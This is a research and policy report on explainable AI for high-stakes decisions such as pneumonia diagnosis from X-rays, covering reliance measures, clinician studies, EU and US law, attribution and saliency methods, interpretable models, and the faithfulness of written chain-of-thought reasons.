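# Explainable AI for high-stakes decisions: research needs, evidence and funding priorities

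## What explainable AI is and why it is proposed for high-stakes decisions

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that tries to show people why an artificial intelligence system produced a particular output. Early systems applied logical rules to symbols that a person could more or less read, and could print the steps behind a conclusion. Machine learning, in which a program adjusts its own internal numbers to fit a large set of examples, worked far better but left no readable steps. DARPA, the United States defence research agency, gave this history in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), its call for proposals to solve the problem. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper critical of the field, credit DARPA's programme with turning scattered work into a formal research enterprise.

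An explanation, in this setting, is any information that accompanies a model's output and has the purpose of showing why the model produced it.

### An X-ray, a model and a doctor

A patient comes to hospital with a fever and a cough. A radiographer takes a chest X-ray, a computer model returns "pneumonia, probability 0.87", and a doctor decides whether to start treatment. The model is a mathematical function that takes the brightness of each point in the image and outputs a number. To turn this number into a yes or no, the hospital picks a threshold, say 0.5, and treats anything above it as a finding of pneumonia.

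*CheXNet* (2017) describes a 121-layer neural network trained on 112,120 chest X-rays. The network returns a probability of pneumonia and a heat map highlighting the regions of the image that most influenced that estimate.

Such a network is opaque even though its owner can print every number it contains, because the millions of multiplications between the image and the 0.87 do not correspond to anything a doctor would recognise as a reason. Opacity also depends on who is looking. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish between developers who cannot follow the computation, medical experts who can find no medical science in it, and lay users who can make no everyday sense of it.

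With only the 0.87, the doctor has to judge the finding from her own reading of the image and her general experience of the model. The heat map is meant to show which parts of the image influenced this particular output. She may take the finding more seriously if the colour lies over a cloudy patch in the lower right lung, but she has a reason to doubt it if the colour lies over the edge of the film. Much of the case for funding explanations rests on their potential to give users such reasons for doubt.

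A heat map is one form of feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it affected the output. It is also a post-hoc explanation, computed afterwards for a model that was not designed to be understood. One alternative is an inherently interpretable model, simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation, such as a score that adds one point for age over 65 and another for rapid breathing. Another is mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by its internal components and computations. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually determined the output, matters for all of these approaches. A heat map can look clear and medically sensible but still misdescribe the model.

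Funders define explainable AI more broadly. In 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British public research funder, opened a call titled *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*. Its examples of explainable AI research include most of the above, as well as methods for estimating how uncertain an output is. An uncertainty estimate may well help the doctor judge how far to rely on the 0.87, but it doesn't explain where that number came from. Funding for explainable AI therefore does not always support research that produces explanations.

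### What makes a decision high-stakes

UKRI lists healthcare, finance, national security and public decision-making as high-stakes settings. These belong together because a wrong decision can do serious harm, is hard to reverse, and is one that a particular person must answer for. If a doctor leaves pneumonia untreated, for example, the patient can be seriously harmed, starting antibiotics two days late does not undo the delay, and the doctor who signed the treatment order may have to defend it. The same features apply when a judge refuses bail or an officer approves a strike. They are weaker in a loan refusal, because the applicant can try another bank, and absent from a film recommendation.

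A more accurate model is not enough on its own, because a person still answers for the decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS puts most weight on real-time oversight, when that person can still step in before an output takes effect. It also warns against using the human's presence to deflect accountability for the system. A doctor who cannot tell a model's good outputs from its bad ones is responsible for decisions over which they have little control.

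### Acceptance, error-catching and contest

People who argue for funding explanations give three different reasons, and often run them together.

The most common argument for explainable AI is that users will not adopt a tool they cannot understand. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of cardiovascular clinicians, describes the lack of explanations as one of the main barriers to clinical use. For defence, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites a national commission's warning that operators will not use unpredictable systems and Congress will not fund them. UKRI's background to its call refers to barriers to "trust, regulation, adoption, and deployment". Some of the definitions of explainable AI in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, go further and make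 trust part of the field's purpose. The argument is reasonable, because an accurate X-ray model cannot help patients if doctors do not use it.

Catching errors is a more demanding aim. The explanation should let the doctor notice that this 0.87 is one of the model's mistakes. DARPA directed its 2016 call at end users who depend on a system's recommendations, and it listed the capabilities it wanted roughly in order of difficulty. The easiest was explaining single decisions, followed by explaining the strengths and weaknesses of the whole model, and the hardest was letting the user identify and correct mistakes. DARPA cautioned that not all of this might be possible, especially correction. The programme manager's slides from a year later, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), still include "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" among the user's questions.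 DARPA writes on its programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that its goal is for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" these systems. Trusting a model appropriately means accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

The remaining reason is that the person affected by a decision may want to contest it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse. A person seeking recourse treats the decision as correct and needs to know what to change, such as paying off a debt before applying again. A person contesting the decision presumes it may be wrong and looks for evidence to overturn it.

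Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that standard explanations can show that a model went wrong about a particular person. A feature attribution might show, for example, that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chance of approval. That looks absurd and suggests that the model goes wrong somewhere among applicants like her, but it does not show that the model went wrong about her. They propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the individual case, none of which is the kind of explanation a heat map offers. All three also apply in hospitals. The data may be wrong, as when someone has filed another patient's X-ray under her name. The decision may have left out evidence that would have overruled it, such as a laboratory test. Or a second, equally well-supported model may give the opposite answer.

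### How one aim can succeed while another fails

To distinguish acceptance from error-catching precisely, suppose the doctor reads 1,000 X-rays using the model's outputs, and later tests establish who had pneumonia. The model was right about 900 patients and wrong about 100. The doctor's catch rate is the share of the 100 wrong outputs that she rejects, and her wrongful override rate is the share of the 900 right outputs that she rejects.

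Overreliance is following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure both, uses the same definitions. Older research on automation, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces to 1997, calls these errors misuse and disuse. If the doctor accepts a false "no pneumonia" and sends a sick patient home, she has over-relied. If she dismisses a correct "pneumonia" and sends the patient home, she has under-relied.

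| Doctor's situation | Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | Right outputs rejected (of 900) | Final errors (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| An explanation that makes her more trusting | 40 | 36 | 96 |
| An explanation that helps her tell right outputs from wrong | 75 | 45 | 70 |

Without an explanation, the doctor catches 60% of the model's errors but still ends with 130 mistakes, compared with 100 for the model alone. The model is right nine times as often as it is wrong, so by wrongly overriding 10% of its correct outputs she adds 90 mistakes, more than the 60 she corrects. In general, if the model errs on a share *e* of cases, a doctor who catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *w* of its correct outputs improves on it only when *c* × *e* is greater than *w* × (1 − *e*). When *e* is 10%, *c* must be more than nine times *w*.

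The trusting doctor sees a heat map with every output, including the wrong ones. If the heat maps make every output look carefully produced, she checks all 1,000 images less closely, and the share of the model's mistakes she catches falls from 60% to 40%. A funder who wanted doctors to accept the model's outputs would count this as a success, and total errors do fall, because she lets through 20 more mistakes but overrides 54 fewer correct outputs. Patients may still be worse off if the 20 mistakes are missed pneumonias and the 54 overrides would mostly have led to unnecessary antibiotics.

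*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, which explains why the two rates should be shown together. Signal detection theory measures separately how well a person can tell a signal from noise and how readily she reports one. The usual measure of the first, *d*′, is the difference between the two rates after each is converted to a position on a normal curve. It is about 1.5 in the first two rows of the table and 2.3 in the last. The trusting doctor has become no better at recognising the model's errors; she objects less often whether the model is right or wrong. Reporting only her catch rate or only her total errors would hide that.

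A questionnaire about trust would not reveal it either, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may think highly of a system because it tends to agree with them, or may have to rely on a system they distrust.

The aims can also diverge in the other direction. A doctor who keeps seeing colour on the edge of the film may catch more errors for a month, then stop opening the tool, even on days when it is right. A patient who obtains the record of what the model used may win her complaint without affecting how many errors doctors catch, because her treatment ended weeks ago.

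### Explaining one decision and auditing a model

Explanations can serve developers and auditors as well as doctors. Developers and auditors examine the model as a whole, over many cases and with no patient waiting. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) draw a corresponding technical distinction between local methods, which explain the output for one individual, and global methods, which describe the model in aggregate.

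*Risk Prediction of Cardiovascular Events by Exploration of Molecular Data* describes an accurate model for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that was responding to the patients' shoulders, because staff had positioned infected patients in a consistent way for imaging. A developer who audits the model and sees the shoulders highlighted in image after image can withdraw or retrain it. A doctor sees only one image and has to decide whether an oddly placed highlight means the diagnosis is wrong. This is much harder, because a model can reach the right diagnosis for a bad reason.

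Much of the disagreement over explainable AI in medicine comes from this difference. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that existing methods are unlikely to deliver their promised benefits for decisions about individual patients. They favor rigorous validation of the model instead, and caution against requiring explanations for clinical use. *Clinical deployment environments* acknowledges that the methods cannot yet establish whether a given recommendation is correct, but still recommends prioritizing them for troubleshooting by developers and checks by auditors.

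Cinà and colleagues defend explanations for individual cases too, but they concede that images are a problem. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so when a heat map colours an area, the doctor cannot know whether the model responded to what she sees there. They argue that health records are different because if the explanation picks out body mass index and blood glucose, a clinician understands those variables and can judge whether they ought to matter. On this view, the running example is close to the hardest case for explanations, and a points score or a model built on laboratory values is a fairer test.

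A more general objection is that explanations are unnecessary if the tool works. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades on the basis of clinical testing, although its mechanism is still not fully understood. Cinà and colleagues answer that a model can be both tested and explained, and that medicine already restricts complex equipment such as radiography machines to specialists, who know enough about how it works to control its failures. Explanations could therefore add something to a well-tested model, but it remains an open question whether doctors who are shown a heat map perform better than those who are not.

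### The open question for a funder

Funders need to know whether showing an explanation to the person deciding a case helps that person catch more of the model's errors without leading them to override so many correct outputs that the gain disappears. They also need to know whether explanations do this better than anything else the same money could buy, including validating the model.

UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years and names explainable AI among its areas of strength. Its 2026 call offers up to £10 million, with a full cost of up to £602,500 for a single project. With this much money involved, it matters whether a grant is meant to increase acceptance or reduce undetected errors. Evidence that doctors like a tool and use it can show that they accept it, but not that fewer errors go undetected, and a doctor who trusts the tool may miss more of its errors. A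 funder who has not said which purpose the money serves will find it hard to tell afterwards whether a project failed.

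## Who needs an explanation, and for what

A funder can set out the purpose of an explanation in a written requirement that specifies who will read it, when, how much time they will have, what choice they will make, and what they can check the explanation against.

Whether an explanation can expose errors depends largely on what other evidence the user can check. If a heat map highlights the lower right lung, the doctor can look at that part of the image, listen to that side of the chest and compare last year's X-ray. Without other evidence, she can only judge whether the heat map looks sensible, and it may look sensible even when the diagnosis is wrong.

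### One X-ray model, five readers

The doctor on the ward has a few minutes per patient. The model's output of 0.87 affects the patient only through her decision to start antibiotics, wait, or order another test. She can check an explanation against the image, the examination and the blood results, if she has them. Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* that explanations matter more in poorer countries, where doctors have few confirmatory tests. Those doctors do have a greater need for explanations, but the shortage of tests also gives them fewer ways to tell when an explanation is wrong.

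The patient reads the explanation later, perhaps after going home untreated and coming back worse. He has weeks to choose whether to accept the decision, seek a second opinion or complain. Colour on an X-ray is of little use to him. A record of which data the hospital used and how much weight the doctor gave the model is more useful, because he may know that an entry is false.

A hospital considering the tool has months to decide whether to buy it, which wards will use it and what threshold to set. It can run the model on a few thousand of its own old X-rays with known diagnoses, and explanations of single cases add little to that. A description of where the model tends to fail, such as on images from portable machines, would help the hospital decide what to test.

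A developer can test an explanation by changing the input and running the model again. If heat maps keep highlighting patients' shoulders, she can blank out the shoulders and see whether the diagnosis changes. A rough explanation is good enough for her because a false lead wastes an afternoon, whereas at the bedside it may keep a patient from getting the right treatment.

A regulator decides whether the product may go on sale and, later, whether to restrict or recall it. It works from technical files and test results, and may need to question the company. The 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act (EUR-Lex) empowers the AI Office, which supervises some systems directly, to order companies to provide access to those systems and explanations of them. Such an explanation may be an engineer's answers to questions rather than a heat map.

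### What clinicians say they want

Most direct evidence of what users want comes from interviews, and what clinicians want is quite specific. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina a mock-up of a tool that displays a patient's risk of viral failure (when treatment stops keeping the virus down), along with a feature attribution. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists looked first for the laboratory values they already use. One participant said that the viral load already gave them a risk assessment and that they needed something to intervene on.

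Some participants wanted the attribution for that purpose. The same clinician suggested that if a patient had a 67% risk and homelessness accounted for 15% of it, social workers could look for housing. That use needs more evidence before anyone funds it, because finding the patient a home could lower the model's estimate without lowering the actual risk. Participants also wanted to know when each fact had entered the record, since a note of injection drug use might be years old. This more modest request looks sounder, because a date is easy to display and gives the clinician a concrete reason to discount a prediction.

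Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Ten wanted information they could act on, seven wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional, and six wanted to see how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. The researchers also showed them two explanation methods that gave different reasons for the same alert. In one case, none of the second method's three factors matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm. These discrepancies did not trouble participants much, provided the alert was right. Every alert in the exercise was right, so the study did not test how they would treat a false one. But one nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor,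 so an odd explanation would not lead a user like her to doubt the alert.

Both studies suggest that some clinicians look at explanations mainly when they disagree with the model. One participant in Wu and colleagues' study would open the explanation only if the predicted risk differed from their own estimate. Rahman and colleagues describe senior staff similarly, but say these staff may also look when an output offers something new.

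This habit limits how much optional explanations can help. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example reads all 1,000 X-rays herself before seeing the model's output. She disagrees with the model on 70 of the 100 cases it gets wrong and on 135 of the 900 it gets right, so she opens 205 explanations. The model is right in about two-thirds of those cases, where a good explanation would help mostly by stopping her from overriding it. In the other 30 cases the model gets wrong, she makes the same mistake and doesn't open the explanation. Her catch rate therefore cannot exceed 70%, however good the explanations are, so she could not reach the 75% in the last row of the earlier table.

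*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) found that seeing the model's uncertainty and the factors for and against its prediction helped psychologists at a Danish online clinic trust it. They trusted it only for low-risk tasks, such as screening patients before an interview, and wanted ongoing evaluation data to maintain that trust.

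The three studies recorded what clinicians said about a tool, but none measured whether they made better decisions with it, so the findings are not evidence of benefit. Wu and colleagues' model was not running during the sessions. People can sincerely ask for a feature that does not improve their accuracy, or reduces it. Interviews are better at showing when an explanation is likely to go unread, which a funder should know before paying for a trial.

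### Lending, courts, child welfare and defence

The same questions give different answers elsewhere.

| Setting | Reader and choice | Typical time | What the reader can check against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Loan officer: approve, refuse or ask for more documents | Hours to days | Payslips, bank statements, credit file |
| Lending | Applicant: correct the data, reapply or complain | Weeks | Own knowledge of their finances |
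| Bail | Judge: release, set conditions or detain | Minutes | Case file, arguments from both sides |
| Child welfare | Hotline worker: open an investigation or not | Minutes to hours | The caller's account, earlier agency records |
| Defence | Operator: strike, hold or look again | Seconds to hours | Other sensors and human reports, if any |

Hospitals can usually learn from later tests and the course of the illness who had pneumonia, an advantage the table doesn't show. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a judge never learns whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. If a hotline worker closes a case, abuse may stay hidden. To measure catch rates in these fields, researchers have to use old cases with known outcomes or construct cases, and neither quite matches the decisions people face at work.

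Affected people also differ in whether they can challenge a decision. Applicants, defendants and parents can do so if they get usable reasons in time. The target of a military strike cannot, so the case for explanations in defence depends on the operator catching the error before the strike.

### What the law requires

Some legal duties give the affected person a reason to contest. Others try to help the user notice errors.

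The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which it identifies through two annexes. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Annex III covers uses such as credit assessment, law enforcement and justice, and Annex I covers products such as medical devices. The X-ray model would normally fall under Annex I. The Act exempts purely military systems.

*Article 13* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The second paragraph of RGPD's *Article 13* also requires them to supply clear and complete instructions, and this is the requirement that serves the hospital buyer.

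Article 14 comes closest to requiring help with catching errors. The people overseeing a system must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 14*). But awareness is a weak standard, because a doctor can know about overreliance and still accept a false "no pneumonia". Neither article sets a catch rate that a product must reach.

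Neither article applies yet. The amendment on EUR-Lex moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and set 2 August 2028 for Annex I. A model already on the market before the relevant date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law protects people well enough to limit duties such as those in Articles 13 and 14, so nobody can yet say exactly what an X-ray tool will have to show. The technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published so far, on quality management.

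Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a person seriously affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers most Annex III systems, so a refused borrower may have it, but our pneumonia patient does not. Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. It is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before those rules apply.

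An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who had sought a phone contract and been rated financially unreliable by an algorithm (C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). The court held that the GDPR entitles her to an account of how the company actually used her data, in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, interprets the ruling as requiring enough detail for a person to recognise a breach and complain.

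The court accepted that it might be enough to say how much different personal data would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues' distinction implies that this helps with recourse but doesn't show that the original decision was wrong. The right also concerns automated decisions, so it will rarely apply to a patient whose doctor actually makes the decision.

American lenders have worked under a comparable duty for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal, and those reasons must reflect the factors the lender actually used. When a lender uses a machine-learning model, the law in effect requires the explanation to be faithful to the model. But the official commentary allows the lender to write "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant. The rule gives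 applicants reasons they can contest or correct, but it does little to help a loan officer notice a bad output.

The American rule on clinical software has the opposite aim, which is to help clinicians catch errors. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends describing the software's inputs, logic and validation in plain language. It also acknowledges that clinicians making time-critical decisions may not have time for such a review. A company can meet this condition without measuring whether clinicians find mistakes, because the condition requires only that they be able to review the basis.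 The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images, so adding a heat map to the X-ray model would not take it out of device regulation.

### A filled-in requirement for the X-ray case

The requirement below covers only explanations for the doctor. Every output must come with one, because if explanations were optional, she would miss the errors that she and the model share. The numbers come from the earlier illustration. A real hospital would set its own by weighing missed pneumonias against unnecessary antibiotics.

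| Question | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Who reads it? | The ward doctor treating the patient, who is not a radiologist |
| At what moment? | After she has recorded her own reading of the X-ray, before she signs the treatment order |
| With how much time? | 30 seconds, with more detail if she wants it |
| To make which choice? | Start antibiotics, withhold them, or order another test or a radiologist's opinion |
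| What can she check it against? | The image, an earlier X-ray, the examination and blood results |
| What counts as success? | She rejects at least 75 of 100 wrong outputs, up from 60, and no more than 45 of 900 right ones, down from 90 |
| Compared with what? | The same doctors and the same model output, without the explanation |

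## How explanations are made and checked against the model

An explanation can meet every line of the ward doctor's requirement and still misdescribe the model. Suppose the 0.87 came from a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray, but the heat map colours the lower right lung. The doctor will check the lung, where she may well see a faint cloudiness, and won't think about the tag. Researchers can test for this kind of error before any doctor takes part in a trial. The available tests depend on how the explanation method works.

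| Kind of explanation | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The model, one patient's data, and a rule for treating an input as absent | A number for each input |
| Heat map | The model and one image | A number for each point or region, shown as colour |
| Similar past cases | The model, one case and the training data | Training cases, ranked |
| Counterfactual | The model and one case | A small change that would reverse the output |
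| Concept-based explanation | The model and example images of a concept, such as fluid around the lung | How far the output depends on that concept |
| Inherently interpretable model | Training data and a limit on the model's form | A model whose own calculation is the explanation |
| Written rationale | A language model and a question | Text giving reasons |
| Mechanistic interpretability | The model's internal numbers as it runs | Components, and what each contributes |

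### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Suppose a model predicts the risk of pneumonia from two signs, fever and low blood oxygen. It predicts 10% for a patient with neither, 20% with fever alone, 14% with low blood oxygen alone and 40% with both. For a patient with both, a feature attribution has to divide the 30-point rise between the two signs.

A's contribution depends on when it is added. Adding A first raises the risk by 10 points, from 10% to 20%. Adding it after B raises the risk by 26 points, from 14% to 40%. A gets the average, which is 18 points. B adds 4 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so B gets 12. The two credits sum to 30 points, the full rise from 10% to 40%.

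This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on it. For a model with *n* inputs, the credit for input *i* is

credit(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of the other inputs, including the empty group. |*S*| is the number of inputs in the group, and *f*(*S*) is the model's output when it has only those inputs. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the group *S* comes before *i*. With two inputs, this share is always ½, so A's credit is ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 14) = 18.

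Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that give each input a credit and add the credits up, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the credits account for the whole output, an absent input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

The proof does not define what "absent" means. Most models need a value for every input, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other patients and averages the results. It usually treats the inputs as independent, which can produce impossible patients, such as an adult with a newborn's weight. The number of groups doubles with each new input and exceeds a million at 20 inputs, so the software usually estimates the credits from a sample of groups.

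LIME, an older method, repeatedly switches off parts of the input, records the model's output each time, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Variants close to the original case count most in the fit. In an image, LIME switches off patches by replacing them with the average of their surroundings. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb and do not give Shapley values.

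A credit of 18 points for fever does not mean that fever causes pneumonia. Fever is a result of the infection, and a drug that reduced it would lower the predicted risk without treating the disease. The 18 points are also not the amount the prediction would fall if this patient had no fever. It would fall by 26 points, to 14%.

Quite different models can produce the same credits. If A alone gave 28% and B alone gave 22%, with 10% and 40% as before, the credits would again be 18 and 12. In that model the effects of fever and low oxygen add up, whereas in the first model they reinforce each other by 16 points. The credits are correct for both models, so a doctor who sees only the credits cannot tell which model she has.

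### How a heat map gets its colours

Many heat maps start from the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if one point in the image became slightly brighter. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the main variants. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank reference image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several copies of the image with random noise added. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, a coarse grid of detected patterns, so it colours broad patches.

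Occlusion is simpler to follow. The software covers one region of the image, runs the model again and records how much the score changes, then repeats this across the image. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* applies the method to lung cancer screening and notes the computing time it requires, which was manageable for the study's 20 images.

All of these methods show where a model's evidence lies, but not how the model used it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a dog photograph whose heat map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its heat map for "transverse flute". Similarly, a coloured patch in the lower right lung on an X-ray could accompany a prediction of either "pneumonia" or "collapsed lung".

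### Similar cases, counterfactuals and concepts

An explanation by similar cases might show the doctor three old X-rays with their confirmed diagnoses. These can be chosen with influence functions, which estimate how the model's output for the new patient would change if a given training image had been given more or less weight in training. Another method picks the training images whose internal representations in the network are closest to that of the new patient's X-ray. With either method, the doctor has to guess which shared feature mattered.

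A counterfactual explanation is found by searching for the smallest change to the input that would reverse the output. Rudin gives the example of a refused applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. She objects that the smallest change differs from person to person, and that the method cannot use facts outside the database. Like feature attributions, counterfactuals are easier to use with tables than with images.

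Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, ask which of the patient's inputs are enough to guarantee the model's output, whatever the others are. They look for a minimal set, from which no input can be dropped without losing the guarantee. Unlike a Shapley credit, such a set provides a logical guarantee about the model. In the two-input example, if the hospital treats any risk above 15% as a positive finding, fever alone guarantees one, because the risk is 20% or 40% depending on oxygen. If the threshold is 35%, the explanation has to include both fever and oxygen.

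Concept-based methods explain a model's output in terms a doctor would use, such as fluid around the lung. In one such method, TCAV, a developer collects images that show the fluid and others that don't, then finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two sets. TCAV measures how often a small step in that direction raises the score for pneumonia. It can only test concepts that someone has thought of.

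### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should rarely use opaque models for high-stakes decisions, and so should rarely need post-hoc explanations for those decisions.

Her first argument is about faithfulness. She treats an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. An imperfect explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time, for example, is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know where.

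An explanation that matches a model's outputs may still be wrong about how the model produces them. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, so a simple model could reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS never used it.

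Her second argument is that interpretable models often lose no accuracy. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team more because it exposed errors in the data. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model that uses only age, sex and prior offences is about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. Short models are also harder to miscalculate. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake.

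An algorithm finds such rules by minimising the share of cases they misclassify plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. With λ at 0.01, a rule stays only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard, but it took under a minute on the Broward County data.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect simple models to work, though she presents it as a theory still to be confirmed. Many models usually fit a finite data set about equally well, and if there are enough of them, one is probably simple. She sharply criticizes a graph in DARPA's 2016 call that shows a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, because it is not based on data.

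She proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that such a ban would almost end the use of opaque models in these settings. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are.

The faithfulness argument works best against explanations that imitate the model. The Shapley credits of 18 and 12 don't imitate it. They are true of the model but leave a lot out, so it is fairer to call them incomplete than wrong. The accuracy argument is strong for courts, credit and other decisions based on tables of meaningful facts, where most of Rudin's evidence comes from. For these decisions, a funder loses little by asking every applicant to report the accuracy of the best interpretable model.

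### Whether interpretable models lose accuracy on images

*Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020) agrees with Rudin about simple structured data, but points out that some of AI's most important contributions to medicine have come from opaque models applied to complex data such as medical scans.

Researchers have three main ways to make an image model interpretable. A prototype network compares parts of the new image with stored parts of training images and adds up the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are roughly as accurate as the opaque networks they are based on, and *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* describes a medical example. A patch-based model classifies each small square of the image and combines the results, so each square's contribution is visible. *MedicalPatchNet* does this for chest X-rays. A concept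 bottleneck model first estimates medical findings, such as "bone spur" or "effusion", and then diagnoses from those estimates alone.

Making concept models interpretable has often reduced their accuracy, according to both *NEURO-GUARD* (2025) and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). They can also be expensive, because experts have to label the findings in the training images.

Recent results are better, with interpretable models scoring close to opaque ones. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* describes a patch-based model for early diabetic eye disease that classified 90.6% of its internal test images correctly, comparable to a standard opaque network. *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* reports a score of 95.20% for its concept model and 94.97% for the opaque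 one, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.62 to +3.08 points, so the concept model could still be two points worse. *AnyBottle* (2026) needs no hand-labelled concepts and matches the opaque model it learns from on most of six image collections. It comes within two points on skin lesions.

It is therefore no longer safe to assume that an interpretable image model will be less accurate. But some of these models keep their accuracy by using information they do not show. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* describes designs with a side channel, which carries extra information past the concepts to the final diagnosis.

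*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tries to rebuild each model's predictions from the concept scores it displays, using a standard collection of bird photographs. For one popular type of model, the rebuilt predictions were 7 points less accurate than the model's own, and 15 points less accurate in a harder version of the test. For a standard concept bottleneck, the gap was 3 to 4 points in the easier version.

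Prototype networks have a similar weakness. *SIC* (2025) cites earlier work showing that the region a prototype network highlights is not guaranteed to be the region that produced the match. A model described as inherently interpretable may therefore still give unfaithful explanations. A short points score is faithful by construction because the user can add up the points, but a deep network with an interpretable last step needs testing like any other model.

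### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write out reasons before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought, or justify its answer afterwards. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) explains that writing the reasons first lets the model do more computation before it answers, because each word it writes influences the words that follow. Chain of thought can therefore improve the answer without being a complete record of what produced it.

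Users often do not see this text. They may instead see a summary written by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing". A summary can mislead a doctor if it misdescribes the text, or if the text itself misdescribes the model's computation.

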